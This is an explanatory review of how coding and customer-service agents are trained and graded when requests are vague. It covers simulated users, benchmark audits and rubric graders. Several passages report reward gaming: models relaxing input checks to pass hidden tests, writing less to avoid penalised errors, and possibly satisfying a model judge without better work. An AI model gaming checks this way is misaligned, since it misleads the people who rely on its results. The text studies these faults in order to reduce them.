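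### Which turn gets the credit

A useful question often gets no immediate reward. In a guessing game, asking "Is it a person?" scores zero, and the agent is rewarded only when it gives the right name several turns later. If training credits only that final turn, the agent is discouraged from asking the questions that led to the answer.

UserRL, by Qian and colleagues, compares ways of rewarding an agent in eight environments, including travel planning, customer service and guessing games. One choice is how to score the whole conversation. If a correct guess earns 1, a plain sum gives the same score whether the agent guesses correctly on the second turn or the fourth. A discounted sum multiplies each reward by γ once for every earlier turn. With γ = 0.9, a correct guess is worth 0.9 on the second turn and 0.73 on the fourth, so each question asked before it slightly lowers the score.

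The other choice is how to divide credit between turns. Crediting each turn only with its own reward made training collapse. Giving every turn equal credit and giving earlier turns a discounted share of later rewards both worked. With equal credit, using a discounted sum of rewards instead of a plain sum raised the average score of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 0.51 to 0.57 and that of the 4-billion-parameter model from 0.47 to 0.53. The untrained 4-billion-parameter model scored 0.29. More elaborate ways of dividing credit between turns did not improve results further on average.

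Equal credit still doesn't distinguish a pointless question from a good one in the same conversation. CLEAT avoids this problem by comparing runs with and without a question, but this takes more computing.

Training used five of the eight environments. Of the other three, the closest to the problem of underspecified tasks is one that tests whether the agent can uncover the intent behind a vague request. In that environment, the 4-billion-parameter model improved only from 1.74 to 1.81, and a 32-billion-parameter model without this training scored 1.83. Most of the average gain came from other skills, such as travel planning, where the score rose from 0.14 to 0.51.

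UserRL and CLARITI both begin training with supervised examples. Without them, UserRL's models levelled off early at a lower score. Reinforcement learning can strengthen a habit of asking good questions only if the model already asks some.

### Answers that are already in the files

The mailbox example showed that searching can be better than asking, even when the user knows the answer. Most of these rewards don't train an agent to search first. CLARITI loses points for a question whose answer is in the issue, but not for one whose answer is only in the project's files, which it can't search before asking. About 36% of its questions concern software versions or reproduction steps, which a coding agent can often work out without asking.

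The effort score in PPP comes closer, because it penalises questions that require the user to read the code. When trained without that score, the agent asked more and more medium- and high-effort questions, which Sun and colleagues describe as becoming lazy. But a question still counts as low-effort whenever the precise prompt contains the answer, even if the agent could have found it in a file. "Which Ana?" would carry no penalty, although her name is in the mailbox. If c is zero and searching carries any penalty, the agent should always ask.

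A designer could correct this by applying a small penalty to every question, including the easy ones, and penalizing searches less than questions. CLEAT's comparison would also help if the agent can search in the runs where it proceeds without an answer, because the question's measured value falls to zero when the agent finds the right Ana by itself.

### Rewards that fit one simulator

The reward also depends on how the simulated user behaves. To avoid rewarding vague questions, Deng and colleagues trained with a stricter simulated user than τ-bench normally provides, one that gives task-specific information only in reply to a specific and relevant question. The agent then learns to ask specific questions, but its questions may become more exact than they need to be with people, who often answer vague ones helpfully.

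Testing an agent with a different simulated user from the one it trained with is a partial check on whether its training carries over. The PPP agent, trained with GPT-5 Nano as the user, scored between 54.7 and 58.1 on finding functions when tested with five different models as the user. Its share of low-effort sessions varied more, from 75% to 89%. Qian and colleagues trained with Qwen3-32B as the user and tested with GPT-4o. Using GPT-4o for training too generally gave higher scores, and they suggest this was partly because the agent had practised with the same simulated user it was tested with.

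All the simulators are language models, however, and they may share tendencies that people lack. Vijayvargiya and colleagues used different models for training and testing, but in the tests GPT-5 wrote the vague issues, answered the questions and judged whether they were answerable. Their simulated user has exactly the information in the full issue, while a real user may know less or more.

The reported gains for CLARITI, CLEAT, PPP, SpeakRL and the information gain reward were all obtained with simulated users. So were the gains from Dai and colleagues' training, since the people who played the assistant in their study were also talking to a simulator. The designers chose the penalties of 0.1 for an unanswerable question and 0.02 for a turn. A manager between meetings might set them much higher, which would change the best policy.

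Qian and colleagues tested trained agents with people in two guessing games. When people replaced GPT-4o as the user, the 4-billion-parameter model's score rose from 0.18 to 0.30 in one game and from 0.61 to 0.78 in the other. People gave fuller hints than the simulator, which mostly answered yes, no or maybe. Because only the user changed, this comparison doesn't measure how much training helped. The players also had no reason to mind questions, which are the point of the game, so their patience is a poor guide to how many questions people would accept at work.

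## Do simulated users behave enough like people to train against?

A simulated user is probably easier to work with than a person in most work, although people were more helpful than the simulator in Qian and colleagues' guessing games. A simulator never loses patience and isn't affected by the result. Lin and Tomlin argue in *User simulators bridge RL with real-world interaction* that this is a serious problem for training, because reinforcement learning exploits every unrealistic feature of a simulator. If an odd phrasing makes the simulator cooperate, a long enough training run will find and reinforce it, even if it wouldn't work on a person.

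### Students, patients and shoppers

A language model that plays a beginner in linear algebra understands any explanation at once. It may also correct the tutor's mistakes or prove a graduate-level theorem. A tutor trained with this simulated student succeeds whatever it says, so it never learns what to do when a student is confused.

A simulated patient has all its symptoms in its prompt and lists them for the doctor, while real patients hold things back or don't realise that a symptom matters. A designer can tell the simulator not to mention a fact until the agent asks, as in many of the practice tasks described earlier. Lin and Tomlin doubt that such rules scale, and think they are little better than telling the doctor to ask more questions. But withholding a fact does at least reward the agent for asking. The agent still learns only that a direct question gets a direct answer, while a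 real patient may need several differently worded questions before remembering.

In a third example, the simulated user wants to buy a first espresso machine that is durable and easy to clean. It accepts any reasonable machine the agent suggests, because nothing in its prompt gives it a reason to refuse. A real buyer imagines scrubbing the machine every week, or waiting for a spare part, and compares several models. Telling the simulated user to be persistent makes it stubborn without giving it reasons. An agent trained with this simulated user does not need to find out what the buyer cares about.

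Lin and Tomlin support their argument with examples and with earlier research on cooperative games, where agents that had practised only with other programs often played badly with people. They don't measure how far simulated users differ from real ones. They also suggest that a simulator may need to reproduce only the human behaviour that matters for the task.

### People in place of the simulated customer

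*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference between simulated and real users on τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark that several of the training studies above used as a test. Each τ-bench task gives the customer a written goal with some constraints, such as booking a one-way flight from New York to Seattle. The agent has the company's policies and tools for reading and changing a database. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the expected result and gives a reward of 1 or 0.

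Zhou and colleagues replaced the usual simulated customer with 451 adults in the United States. Three people worked on each of 165 airline and retail tasks, which gave 495 conversations, and each person then answered a survey about the agent. The researchers also had 31 language models play the same customers. Other researchers had trained four of these models to imitate users or people in general. The agent was GPT-5.2 throughout.

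The comparison covers four dimensions of behaviour:

- communication style, such as the length and politeness of messages
- information, meaning how many names, order numbers and other details the customer gives, and how early
- clarification, such as expressions of doubt and questions to the agent
- reactions to errors, such as frustration, accusations and changes of approach.

Each dimension combines several features. If a feature has the value M for a simulator and H for people, the simulator scores

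100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H).

For example, 49.0% of GPT-4o's messages were polite, compared with 15.3% of people's, which gives a score of 48. Messages of three words or fewer made up 1.0% of GPT-4o's messages and 29.0% of people's, for a score of 7.

Two further scores cover results and opinions. For the results score, the researchers sort the tasks into five bands of difficulty and measure the difference between the agent's success rates with the simulator and with people in each band. For the opinions score, the simulator fills in the same survey as people, and the researchers compare the ratings. The overall index is the average of all six scores.

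| Customer | Style | Information | Clarification | Reactions | Success rates | Ratings | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 91.9 | 97.4 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 88.1 | 74.3 | 76.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 47.3 | 77.4 | 73.3 | 88.1 | 82.8 | 72.1 | 73.5 |
| GPT-4o | 31.5 | 84.4 | 74.6 | 72.4 | 90.4 | 73.7 | 71.2 |
| UserLM-8B | 30.8 | 50.8 | 56.8 | 80.0 | 86.0 | 67.4 | 62.0 |
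| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.1 | 67.1 | 48.9 | 45.3 | 89.9 | 75.1 | 61.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.4 | 71.2 | 50.8 | 48.9 | 91.9 | 72.7 | 60.3 |

People scored below 100 because the three groups of participants also differed from one another. DeepSeek-V3.1 was the best simulator. The simulators' largest shortfall was in style. More capable models weren't necessarily better simulators. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7, well above the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro. The index rose clearly with general ability only in the GPT series.

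In one retail task, a person and GPT-4o each played a customer who wanted to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and postcode, the person typed "Daiki Johnson 80273", said little else unless asked, and needed eight turns. GPT-4o gave the same details in a full, friendly sentence, added that it didn't remember the order number, and finished in three turns. In an airline task, when the agent opened the wrong booking, the person repeated "Wrong reservation", while GPT-4o apologised and suggested something else the agent could do.

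Zhou and colleagues tried to correct this by prompting GPT-5 mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express doubt and show frustration after mistakes. On 50 tasks, the share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people. But expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for people, and the agent's success rates moved further from those with people. The index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. This was one prompt for one model, so a better prompt might work, but the result shows that correcting one behavior can make others less realistic.

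The index is a rough measure. It includes how often a customer uses dashes, which hardly matters for training an agent. Its score for reactions counts certain words in all messages, without checking whether the agent had just made a mistake. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked near the bottom, yet it matched people's success rates as closely as one group of participants matched another. A simulator can therefore produce realistic success rates without sounding like a person, and a single score doesn't show this difference.

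The participants were also acting out a written role and didn't need the refund or the flight. The researchers discarded conversations in which a participant hadn't followed the role well enough. Real customers are probably more varied than this sample, so the true gap may be larger.

### Inflated success rates and a doubtful reward

GPT-5.2 completed 63.6% of the tasks with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable ones. Zhou and colleagues call such simulators an "easy mode". The agent has less to work out when customers supply all the details early and stay cooperative after a mistake.

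This casts doubt on the absolute scores in studies that use τ-bench, but not necessarily on their comparisons between agents. If every agent gains 14 points from an easy simulated customer, the better agent still scores higher. The ranking would change only if some agents benefited more than others, for example because they are bad at getting information out of terse customers. Only one agent talked to people in this study, so it can't show whether that happens. Zhou and colleagues recommend that developers compare agents broadly with simulators, then repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks with people to check that the ranking holds.

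People were no more likely to judge a task successful when the automatic reward was 1 than when it was 0. They judged the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations with a reward of 0, and a failure or only a partial success in 33% of those with a reward of 1. Their ratings for efficiency and other qualities were also nearly the same in both groups.

Some disagreement is reasonable. If company policy forbids a refund, the agent should refuse it, and the database check scores a correct refusal as 1 even though the customer gets no refund. Customers also can't see the database, so they may be satisfied with a booking that contains an error. The check may also have rejected valid solutions, and later audits found faults in some τ-bench tasks and rewards. We can't tell from the figures how often each of these happened, so they don't show that people were right and the program wrong. But an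 agent trained on this reward alone would have little reason to spare the customer unnecessary steps.

Simulated customers' ratings are not a good substitute for human ratings. On a three-point scale for how human the agent seemed, GPT-5.1's ratings were on average 1.1 points higher than people's. Its ratings were also higher for willingness to use the agent again, but it was slightly less likely to mark the task as complete. This is a reason for caution about training methods in which a language model rates the conversation.

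### A model trained on users' messages

Most user simulators are assistant models instructed to play a user. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) instead trained a model, UserLM-8B, to write the user's side of a conversation. They took about 344,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT chats, and had GPT-4o write a general summary of what each user wanted. UserLM-8B learned to predict each user message from this summary and the conversation so far. It also learned when users stop replying, which assistants playing users rarely get right.

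In ordinary chat, UserLM-8B resembles real users much more closely than an assistant model such as GPT-4o does when it plays the user. A detector of machine-written text gave UserLM-8B's opening messages an average 80% chance of being written by a human, compared with 90% for real users' messages and 3% for GPT-4o's. When an agent suggested a different topic, UserLM-8B kept to its original goal 95% of the time, compared with 71% for GPT-4o.

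Naous and colleagues had GPT-4o, as the assistant, solve 65 mathematics and programming problems with different simulated users. The assistant scored 74.6% when GPT-4o also played the user and 57.4% when UserLM-8B did. They consider the lower score the more realistic estimate, but the separate results make this doubtful.

| Problems | Simulated user | Facts revealed | Assistant's score |
|---|---|---|---|
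| Mathematics | GPT-4o | 97.1% | 85% |
| Mathematics | UserLM-8B | 76.5% | 46% |
| Programming | GPT-4o | 79.1% | 70% |
| Programming | UserLM-8B | 76.6% | 63% |

The assistant needed every fact in the mathematics problems to find the answer, but UserLM-8B left out almost a quarter of the facts. In the programming problems, the two simulators revealed similar amounts and the drop was only 7 points. Much of the overall drop therefore probably comes from problems the assistant couldn't solve with what it was told. A person might leave out a number at first but would eventually have to supply it to get an answer.

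Naous and colleagues also filtered the model's messages, because they found that the unfiltered ones weren't good enough for this experiment. They replaced any message longer than 25 words, since longer ones tended to give away the whole problem, and prevented the model from ending the conversation or repeating itself word for word. Some of the gradual disclosure in these conversations therefore came from the length limit rather than from the model itself.

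### Training with one simulator or another

A simulator that makes an assistant's job harder isn't necessarily better to train with. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested this by training copies of the same assistant, a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion weights, with different simulated users and comparing the results. The main simulators used Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. One was the usual kind, with that model prompted to role-play a user. For another, the researchers fine-tuned the model on users' messages from about 269,000 WildChat conversations, following the UserLM method.

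In each training conversation, the simulated user had a general goal that the assistant couldn't see, and each sent up to five messages. Two language models then read the conversation and the goal and rated the assistant's helpfulness from 0 to 10. Training used GRPO with the average of their ratings as the reward. Only the simulated user varied between training runs.

The researchers then asked 283 people to write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement with two assistants at once. Participants took at least five turns, and at each one they saw the assistants' replies side by side, chose one, and continued from it.

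| Comparison | Win rate for the first assistant | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with role-playing user, against untrained | 50.6% | 46.5% to 54.9% |
| Trained with fine-tuned user, against untrained | 58.1% | 54.3% to 61.8% |
| Trained with fine-tuned user, against trained with role-playing user | 57.3% | 53.4% to 61.1% |

Training with the role-playing user raised the assistant's score in conversations with that user from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100, but made no detectable difference to people. A developer who tested the assistant only with the role-playing user would have overestimated how much the training helped people.

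The comparison mixes the effect of how the simulated users continued a conversation with the effect of how they opened it. The role-playing user invented its opening message, while the fine-tuned one always began with a real message from WildChat. Suh and colleagues also built role-playing users that began with a real message, but people didn't try the assistants trained with them. The evidence on those assistants comes from WildBench, a set of 1,024 real conversations. The assistant writes the next reply in each conversation, and language models check it against a list of criteria. The table gives each assistant's win rate against the untrained one, with margins of error of 2.4 to 2.7 points.

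| Simulated user in training | Weights in the simulator | Win rate on WildBench |
|---|---|---|
| Role-playing | 14 billion | 55.4% |
| Role-playing, real first message | 14 billion | 59.9% |
| Role-playing, real first message and varied personas | 14 billion | 61.3% |
| The same, with the newer Qwen3 | 14 billion | 60.0% |
| The same, with the newer Qwen3 | 32 billion | 63.3% |
| Fine-tuned on real messages | 7 billion | 67.9% |
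| Fine-tuned on real messages | 14 billion | 68.4% |
| Fine-tuned on real messages | 32 billion | 75.0% |

Starting the simulated user from a real first message clearly helped. Adding personas, such as an impatient user or one who makes many typing errors, brought no clear further gain, since the assistants trained with and without them were level in a direct comparison. Fine-tuning the simulated user helped further. In 60.0% of comparisons, the assistant trained with the 14-billion-parameter fine-tuned user beat the one trained with a role-playing user that also started from real messages. WildBench somewhat favours this method because its conversations come from the same source as the fine-tuning data, although the researchers kept them out of training.

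Simulator size mattered mainly for the fine-tuned simulators. The assistant trained with the largest one beat the assistants trained with the two smaller ones, which performed about equally. With role-playing simulators, increasing the size from 14 to 32 billion weights made a barely detectable difference (a win rate of 53.3% ± 2.7 points). Suh and colleagues suggest that a larger role-playing model writes more fluently without becoming more typical of real users, while a larger fine-tuned model learns more of the variety in real messages.

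### Meeting an unfamiliar user

Suh and colleagues also tested each assistant with simulators that weren't used in its training. One was a second user simulator, fine-tuned on later WildChat conversations with different assistants. The scores are the judges' ratings from 0 to 100.

| User in the test | Untrained assistant | Trained with role-playing user | Trained with role-playing user, real first message and personas | Trained with fine-tuned user |
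|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-playing | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Role-playing with personas | 63.1 | 79.8 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Fine-tuned | 60.9 | 72.9 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Second fine-tuned | 61.1 | 73.0 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

The assistant trained with the fine-tuned user scored highest in every row. Its lead was small with role-playing users, but with the second fine-tuned user it scored almost 10 points higher than the assistant trained with the basic role-playing user. In conversations with the first fine-tuned user, its lead over an assistant trained with a role-playing user also grew from turn to turn.

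Lin and Tomlin's argument implies that an assistant will learn tricks that work only on the simulator it was trained with. The top row shows little sign of this. If the assistant trained with the role-playing user had learned such tricks, it should have beaten the others when tested with that user, but the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user scored just as well. The results better fit the simpler explanation that assistants trained with cooperative users get too little practice with difficult ones. Larger models, or models trained for longer, might still learn to exploit a simulator's weaknesses.

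Suh and colleagues propose testing with unfamiliar simulators as an inexpensive substitute for testing with people. In this study, the method ranked the assistants correctly but exaggerated the gains. The assistant trained with the basic role-playing user scored 12 points more than the untrained one even with the second fine-tuned user, but people had no preference between the two. The same judge models supplied the reward in training and the scores in this test, so the assistant may have learned to produce responses that those models score highly. The simulated tests also covered many kinds of conversation, while people did only writing tasks.

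### Low resemblance, useful training

UserLM-8B scored 62.0 on the τ-bench index, behind 22 other simulators. Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary assistant from the same family as the role-playing user in the training experiment, scored 69.5. So the kind of simulator that did worse in training seems to score higher on the index. But Zhou and colleagues didn't train any agents, and Suh and colleagues didn't run their simulators on τ-bench, so the two studies tested related models, not the same ones.

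Much of the disagreement probably comes from the difference between open-ended chat and customer service. UserLM-8B learned to pursue a general goal and make up the details, whereas a τ-bench customer has to give the details in its instructions and keep to them. UserLM-8B's messages contained an average of 4.8 names, numbers or other identifiers, compared with 2.6 for people, and it sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent. The agent also succeeded less often with each of the four specialised models than with people, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the models' trouble following complex roles. Invented details did little harm in Suh and colleagues' training because the judges knew only the user's general goal. Suh and colleagues themselves expect a simulator trained on WildChat to struggle with τ-bench's long instructions.

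The two simulators also started from different models. UserLM-8B was built on an 8-billion-parameter model with no training as an assistant, while the simulator in the training experiment was built on a 14-billion-parameter model that already followed instructions. The larger simulator should therefore be better at keeping to a role, although nobody in these studies measured by how much. The index also measures how closely simulators resemble real users on average, whereas an assistant may benefit most from occasional messages that are confusing or incomplete. UserLM-8B scored third-highest of the 31 simulators on reactions to errors, and most of its deficit came from style and information.

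It is unclear what the assistant gained from training against the fine-tuned simulated user. People who preferred this assistant often called its writing more personal, better organised or more attentive to the conversation. Suh and colleagues didn't measure whether it asked better questions or identified missing information.

Another result suggests that the real messages may have mattered more than the simulation. They trained an assistant without a simulated user, by giving it the beginnings of real WildChat conversations and rewarding only its next reply. On WildBench, it matched the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user and beat all three assistants trained with the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 role-playing users. But WildBench also scores a single reply, so neither this training nor this test can reward a question whose benefit comes later. In longer conversations with each of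 the five simulators, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user scored 0.9 to 2.2 points higher.

These were small chat assistants without tools. On the mathematics and coding questions in WildBench, the researchers found no significant difference between training with the fine-tuned user and training with the basic role-playing one. They suggest that success on these questions depends mostly on the ability to solve the problem. A coding agent with a vague request depends more on its user, so it might still benefit from training with the fine-tuned one, but this result gives no evidence that it would. The simulators in the previous section, used to train agents to ask about software issues and travel plans, were mostly role-playing models. Even in simulators rebuilt from recorded coding sessions, only the user's wishes come from real people, and a language model chooses the wording.

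Researchers would need a large collection of real customers' messages to repeat the training experiment for customer service. Suh and colleagues see the 495 τ-bench conversations as a first step, but Zhou and colleagues keep them for testing, because a simulator tested on conversations it was trained on would not get a fair score.

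## How can a realistic task still be graded reliably?

A grader still has to score the agent's finished work, however realistic the simulated user is. Suppose a shop employee asks an agent to "add a button that exports this month's orders to a spreadsheet" and doesn't say whether to include cancelled orders. A test that requires leaving them out may reject work the employee would have accepted, while a test that doesn't check for them may pass a file that overstates the month's sales. The designer can prevent both errors by saying in the prompt whether to include cancelled orders, but then the agent gets no practice with requests that leave something out.

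Both errors also distort training. A false rejection makes good work less likely in future, and a false acceptance reinforces bad work.

### Faulty tests in two benchmarks

The programmers who reviewed SWE-bench Verified before its release missed many faulty tasks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a later audit of 138 of the 500 tasks. OpenAI chose tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. The engineers found serious faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required specific implementation details, which ruled out many correct solutions. In 26, the tests checked for functions that the task description didn't mention. The other seven had miscellaneous faults.

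One task is to change a program that draws diagrams of code. Its tests require a function called get_annotation, but the task description doesn't mention that name, so an agent that picks another name fails even if its diagrams are right. Another task describes one error in a mathematical function, but its tests come from a patch that fixed three. Models often fixed the error described but failed the tests for the other two.

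The 59.4% figure applies only to tasks that o3 found hard, and the 82 tasks it represents make up 16.4% of the benchmark. OpenAI attributes the whole 59.4% to tests that reject correct work in its summary, but only 54.3% to the two kinds of excessive test in its breakdown. Because the audit started from tasks a model had failed, it was likely to find tests that are too strict and miss tests that are too lenient.

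OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after auditing that benchmark too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports OpenAI's audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 of them. A review by agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200 broken tasks (27.4%). A separate review by engineers, five for each task, found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong post about an independent audit of the whole benchmark, estimates that 15% to 24% of tasks are unsolvable. That estimate covers only ambiguities and narrow tests, whereas OpenAI's also includes misleading prompts and tests that let incomplete work pass.

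The best models nevertheless pass 80.3% of the tasks, or about 587. By the lower count only 531 tasks are sound, so at least 56 of the passes must come from broken ones. Some of those tasks have lenient tests. In others, a model may have guessed or remembered a detail that the prompt left out. In an example OpenAI gives from SWE-bench Verified, the tests require a parameter that isn't in the description. GPT-5.2 solved the task, and its reasoning included a reference to the software version that introduced the parameter.

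Official tests seem to reject some correct solutions and accept some wrong ones. In *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions*, GPT-6 Astra graded 150 attempts at 50 SWE-Bench Pro tasks. The benchmark's tests had rejected 32.5% of the attempts that Astra labeled correct and accepted 40.0% of those it labeled wrong. Astra may also have mislabeled some attempts, but these rates are too high to ignore when the tests are used as a training reward.

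In its February audit, OpenAI used the category "wide tests" for tests that check functions missing from the task description. In July, it called the same mismatch "underspecified prompts". A designer can fix the mismatch by changing either the tests or the prompt. Either fix works for a benchmark, but when the goal is to train an agent on vague requests, both can remove the gap the agent was meant to handle.

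### Xiaomi's employees and their requests

*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi, describes turning everyday requests from employees into training tasks. The requests covered new features, bug fixes, code reorganisation and maintenance, and agents wrote tests for the requested behaviour. Other tasks came from GitHub projects, detailed specifications and existing code.

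Xiaomi first compares the tests with the task description and changes or removes any that enforce a requirement the description doesn't contain. A coding agent then attempts each task four times. An auditing agent receives the code, test results and full record of work from all four attempts. It decides what a correct solution needs, judges each attempt, and compares its judgement with the test result. The tests may be too strict if the auditor thinks a failed attempt is correct, or too lenient if it thinks a passing attempt is wrong.

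The last check is for tests whose results vary between runs. For tasks with a reference patch, Xiaomi requires the expected results before and after the patch to stay the same in eight reruns. This catches most badly unstable tests but not all mildly unstable ones. A test that fails at random 30% of the time has only a 6% chance of passing eight times in a row, but one that fails 10% of the time has a 43% chance.

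Four attempts are also a small sample. If one agent in five would choose a certain valid solution that the tests wrongly reject, there is a 41% chance that none of the four attempts uses it. More importantly, the employee never confirms the tests under this procedure. If the agents that write the tests, do the work and audit the results all misread a request the same way, the procedure will not detect the error.

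### When a fair test removes the practice

Suppose the test for the export button expects a file without cancelled orders, but the request doesn't mention them. The designer can handle this in several ways, and each trains a different behaviour.

| The designer's choice | What an agent must do to pass |
|---|---|
| Keep the test, with nobody to ask | Guess right |
| Remove the test | Export the orders in either form |
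| Add the rule to the prompt | Follow the rule |
| Keep the test and give the rule to a simulated user | Ask, or guess right |
| Keep the test and leave evidence of the rule in the project | Look, or guess right |

Xiaomi's alignment step removes the unfair test, while many other pipelines add the rule to the prompt. Both make the reward fair, but neither rewards an agent for noticing that the employee hadn't mentioned cancelled orders.

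OpenAI's definition of an underspecified prompt lets tasks leave more for the agent to infer. It covers only hidden requirements that an agent couldn't reasonably infer, and in the SWE-Bench Pro audit, agents explored each project to see which questions they could answer from its code or conventions. If every sales report in the shop's software leaves out cancelled orders, the export test is fair by this standard without any change to the prompt. Xiaomi's rule, taken literally, would require removing the test.

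After its removal, checking the other reports could even lower an agent's score. Xiaomi deducts part of the reward from successful attempts that are much longer than the rest, on tasks that agents pass often enough. An agent that investigates may generate more text than one that guesses, and it no longer has a better chance of passing to offset any deduction.

Xiaomi restores some credit for careful work in other ways. For some tasks that agents usually pass, a model compares earlier attempts and writes two checklists, one for the quality of the solution and one for conduct, such as gathering evidence and checking the effects of a change. The reward is

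R = R_test × S_solution × S_conduct.

An attempt that passes the tests and scores 0.9 and 0.8 on the checklists gets a reward of 0.72 (0.9 × 0.8), while one that fails the tests gets zero. Two agents that both produce a working export can therefore get different rewards if only one looked at how the shop's other reports handle cancelled orders.

For its remaining coding tasks, Xiaomi mostly has a grading agent compare the attempts at each task. When some pass and some fail, the grader ranks the passing ones, and training reinforces the better ones more. Audits found that models trained without this comparison added code for imagined compatibility problems and relaxed input checks. Such changes raise the chance of passing hidden tests, much as extra submissions let agents in *UserBench* cover several possibilities without asking the user. Models trained with the comparison tended to make smaller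 changes that stayed within the request. Grading accounted for about $330,000, or 12.7%, of the $2.6 million Xiaomi spent on reinforcement learning for its larger model.

### Keeping the tests and hiding the description

The hidden-intent method avoids much of the conflict, because the tests only have to be fair to an agent that has the complete specification. Xiaomi's four-attempt audit would fit well here if the designer ran it on the full version of the task before hiding any of the specification.

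The method takes little extra work when a task with tests already exists. But the tests still miss whatever they missed before, and an agent can benefit from lucky guesses or from a simulated user who reveals too much.

Faults in the tests also carry over. If a test depends on the function name get_annotation, an agent will usually fail unless somebody tells it the name, whether the prompt is long or short. A simulated user who knows the name could help the agent pass, but would also train it to ask people for function names that few of them could give. Such tasks can also make missing information look less harmful in experiments like RealSWE, because an attempt that fails with the full description can't get worse without it.

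Tasks built from finished work can still have these faults. *Reinforcement Learning Without Verifiable Rewards* (Brown, 2026) recommends working backwards from a completed change or document, because the designer then knows that a solution exists. But the request may have other good solutions that the tests reject.

### Checklists and several acceptable results

For office work, Xiaomi uses rubrics made of small yes-or-no items. A program checks exact properties such as database values and file formats, and a language model judges more open-ended content. For the customer list, a program could check that no email address appears twice, and a model could check whether the agent's message to the manager explains what it removed.

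Xiaomi has the same model judge a rubric item repeatedly and compares different models' judgements, since disagreement can reveal that the item is ambiguous. It also collects attempts at the task from models of different abilities, and a reviewing agent revises items that reject good work or accept incomplete work. Some items check that the agent hasn't changed unrelated files, which catches some overreach, but a rubric still misses any requirement or side effect that nobody thought to include.

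Small items are easier to judge than a whole job, but the errors add up. If a model judges each of ten items correctly 97% of the time, and its errors are independent, a perfect piece of work has only a 74% chance of getting all ten marks. Averaging the marks reduces this problem but lets an agent fail an important item and still score 90%. A rule against emailing personal data should therefore be a condition for passing, not one of the ten items. An agent may also learn to write reports that satisfy the model judge without improving the work.

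A grader can also accept several results, as the Sudoku verifier does. For the export button, it could accept a file with or without cancelled orders, as long as the file clearly marks any it includes. But if the employee cares which version they get, the grader will accept work the employee would send back, and the agent will learn to choose whichever version is easiest.

The grader could also require the agent to state its choice. An agent might then add a long list of assumptions to every job, so the grader would have to check that it reported the ones that matter.

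### Looking for one error

Checking every requirement takes time, and nobody can list every input that might break a program. *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) checks a single suspected error in each piece of work. A language model called the critic reads the work and names a likely fault, such as a wrong birth year or an input the program can't handle. An outside check, the validator, then determines whether the fault is real. If it is, the critic scores 1 and the model that did the work scores 0. Otherwise the scores are reversed. Training improves both models.

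Let R(s, a, c) be 1 if answer a to prompt s meets requirement c, and 0 if it doesn't. The answer meets every requirement exactly when

min R(s, a, c) = 1, taken over all requirements c.

If the critic could always find a requirement that the answer fails, when there is one, grading would only need to check that requirement instead of the whole list. In practice, the critic sometimes misses the fault, and the faulty answer gets full marks.

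When Wu, Zhang and colleagues used the method to train Qwen3-8B to write eight-sentence biographies, it needed about 77,000 checks, compared with 439,000 for training that checked every fact. It also produced a higher share of correct facts, 88.9% compared with 86.7%. On short programming problems, the method ran 192,000 test cases, while a standard method ran 7.86 million. One model's average score rose from 55.1 to 56.6 with the critic and to 55.9 with the standard method, so the main benefit there was running fewer tests.

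Two experiments with the smaller Qwen3-4B show how the method can fail. When the validator gave random answers, the share of correct facts fell to 60.7%, slightly below the untrained model's 61.9%. With a fixed critic, the share reached 82.5%, slightly above the 81.7% reached when the critic kept learning. But each biography had about 18 correct facts instead of 22, because the model had partly learned to avoid errors by writing less.

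A vague request makes the validator's job harder. A critic may suspect that the export file includes cancelled orders, and a program can confirm that it does, but whether that is an error depends on what the employee wanted. In a simulated task, a hidden description of the employee's intent could settle the question. Wu, Zhang and colleagues tested only factual writing and short programs, so their results don't show whether this would work for agents given incomplete requests.

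### Graders built from recorded sessions

A recorded session provides more evidence than its opening request because it shows what the user later added, corrected or accepted. *SWE-Together* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) turned 109 of 11,260 coding sessions into tasks. The agent starts with the original request, and a simulated user adds requirements or corrections as needed, based on the agent's progress.

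A language model writes a list of goals for each task before any agent attempts it, and a judge uses the same list for every agent. The score is

score = Σ w_g × m_g,

where w_g is the weight of goal g and m_g is 1 if the agent met it and 0 if not. The weights add up to 1, and an attempt passes with a score of at least 0.85. The goals describe behaviour, so agents can meet them with different code. The judge can inspect the project and the results of tests. Because of the threshold, however, an agent can miss a goal with a weight of 0.1 and still pass.

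Wu, Zhao and colleagues also graded the changes they could extract from the original sessions, and only 73 of 93 passed. Roughly 35% of the unmet goals concerned the process, such as explaining a change to the user, which a finished patch can't show. Some patches were incomplete, and a few contained mistakes. A change that a user accepted is therefore useful evidence of what they wanted, but it isn't always a correct solution.

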